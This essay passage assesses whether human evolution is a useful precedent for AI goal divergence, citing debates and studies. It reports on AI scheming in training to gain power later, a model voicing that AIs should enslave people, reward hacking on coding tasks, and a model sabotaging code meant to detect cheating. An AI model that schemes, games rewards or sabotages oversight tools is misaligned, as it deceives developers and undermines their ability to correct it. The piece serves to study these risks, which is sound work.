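The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, after Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He objected to Pope's conclusion that we shouldn't mention evolution at all when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. He argued that if we dismissed a precedent whenever we understood its mechanism and that mechanism didn't carry over exactly, we would have to reject most arguments from precedent. A reply to Mowshowitz defended the clown example as a case of two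 things that look alike but have completely different causes.

Both sides have a point, because the human case involves more than one mechanism. Culture suddenly began to change faster than selection could act, and this may well have no close parallel in AI. But the problem in Hubinger's red-door example doesn't depend on culture or on two levels of learning. It can arise whenever a system can earn the same score by pursuing different aims, which is possible in both the human case and AI.

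### Did selection have one target?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that selection can reverse direction, whereas the usual argument treats fitness as a fixed goal, like winning at Go. Some conditions favour bacteria that make a poison and its antidote, while others favour bacteria that save energy by making neither. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, always got its reward for winning. Developers can likewise train an AI for one explicit goal from the start, which the post gives as a reason to expect better results than evolution's.

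A commenter replied that the argument needs only drives abstract enough to leave the choice of action open, not a single goal. A blink is nearly the same act every time, whereas curiosity can lead one person to taste a plant and another to launch a rocket. For most of history, nobody could try to wipe out a disease. When people eradicated smallpox, they were using new knowledge to act on an old fear of death and concern for others. An observer who had watched only their behaviour might have thought that a new drive had appeared.

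The post's author answered that people from earlier times would have understood this, since they hated disease too and might have cheered the doctors. We can still understand what motivates Homer's characters, and a tribal warrior who despised office work might come to like our society if he found other ways to earn love and respect in it. The author thought that if an AI's drives carried over to new situations in the same way, we would generally be happy with the result.

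This is reassuring evidence that human drives have stayed recognisable, but we judge them by standards that come from those drives. A developer needs to know whether a system still serves the purpose she trained it for. By that standard, a couple's use of contraception is a large change, even if their great-grandparents would easily have understood it. The author also distinguishes the weak argument that a system's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount from the strong argument that it will drift catastrophically far by default. The smallpox example supports only the weak argument.

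### Nobody was checking

Selection also had no designer who could notice a mistake. When people began to use contraception, nobody adjusted their desires in response. AI developers can look for cases where a system follows the wrong cue and retrain it with those cases included, for example by putting a blue door in some of the mazes.

The comparison can be meaningful even though evolution had no goal, because it requires only that a criterion shaped a system and that the system pursues something else. Developers do have a real advantage in being able to correct mistakes, but the human case offers no evidence of how much this helps, because nobody ever tried to correct our ancestors' wants in this way.

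In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the possibility that an AI might behave well in training because it expects this to give it power later. Such an AI would try to pass any test it recognised. Carlsmith put the chance of such scheming at about 25 per cent if developers used the standard methods of the time to train AIs that had goals and were sophisticated enough to scheme. He said this was a personal judgement.

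Carlsmith uses evolution as a thought experiment. Suppose that human technology stopped advancing and selection went on for a vastly longer time, now that people know about it. They might come to value the spread of their genes for its own sake. They might instead value something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or groups with quite different long-term aims might have large families on purpose, so that their descendants could carry out those aims. The last group corresponds to the scheming AI. Carlsmith has no firm view about which kind of people would win, and he lists several differences that confound the comparison:

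- Selection acts on genomes that build brains that learn values, and not on the values themselves.
- Culture accumulates, and ideas spread by a selection process of their own.
- People who were biding their time under selection would have no clear equivalent of an AI's chance to escape its developers' control.

He adds that for most of our history people had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection couldn't have made them value it. A modern language model may have read about its own training, and can probably represent what its developers want. This weakens the precedent, because an AI might acquire the intended aim more easily than our ancestors could have. But understanding what its developers were looking for would also make it better able to deceive them. To make the comparison fairer, Carlsmith suggests imagining that evolution selected whole brains that already had all the relevant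 concepts, though no such experiment has taken place.

Heylighen points to another difference. Living things have to keep repairing and feeding themselves or they die, and he traces all their values to this need. A language model has no such need and takes its goals from users' requests, so he sees no reason for it to seek survival or power. This is a good objection to the view that an AI will inherit an animal's drives. It doesn't address the problem of the red doors, because a system can pursue the wrong thing without any drive to survive. Heylighen accepts that AI systems find loopholes that earn reward without achieving the intended goal.

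### How much can one case show?

Even without these differences, humans are a single case. Suppose that before looking at any evidence, we think that the share of powerful learners whose aims diverge from their training could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. After s divergences in n cases, our best estimate of that share is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

One case of divergence raises the estimated chance of divergence from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then found ten AI systems whose aims matched their training, the estimate would fall to 2/13, or about 15 per cent. This calculation probably gives the human case too much weight, because it assumes that people and AI systems are examples of the same kind of thing, and Pope denies that they are. Even so, direct evidence from AI systems would soon outweigh the human case.

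It's also unclear how to judge the human case. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* points out that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, so whether we call them "aligned" is a matter of interpretation. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell counts the size of the human population as a success, and so would see no divergence.

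The human case refutes the general claim that a process which selects strongly for an outcome must produce agents that want that outcome, so developers have a reason to check what their systems pursue. It can't show how often training goes wrong, how badly, or whether developers could fix it.

### What do trained systems do?

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, a character called Simplicia argues that "We train for X and get X" can't be as hopeless as the pessimists think, because engineers train networks for very specific tasks all the time. But a system that looks for red things will also do very well in mazes with red doors. To find out what the system is looking for, we have to separate the cue from the outcome, as the beer bottles did for the beetles.

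In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end. The program had no culture or genome, so a learner's goals can diverge from the goal it was trained on without the special features of human evolution. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the program much more likely to collect it, which supports Pope's view that developers can correct such errors once they know where to look.

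Language models can also learn something broader than their trainers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, as well as on the code.

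Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

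Both teams created conditions that made misbehaviour likely, so their percentages don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. Bad behaviour in a test also doesn't show that a model has a lasting aim it values for its own sake. Unlike selection, though, MacDiarmid's team could train the model again on the same tasks and tell it that cheating was acceptable there. It then cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters.
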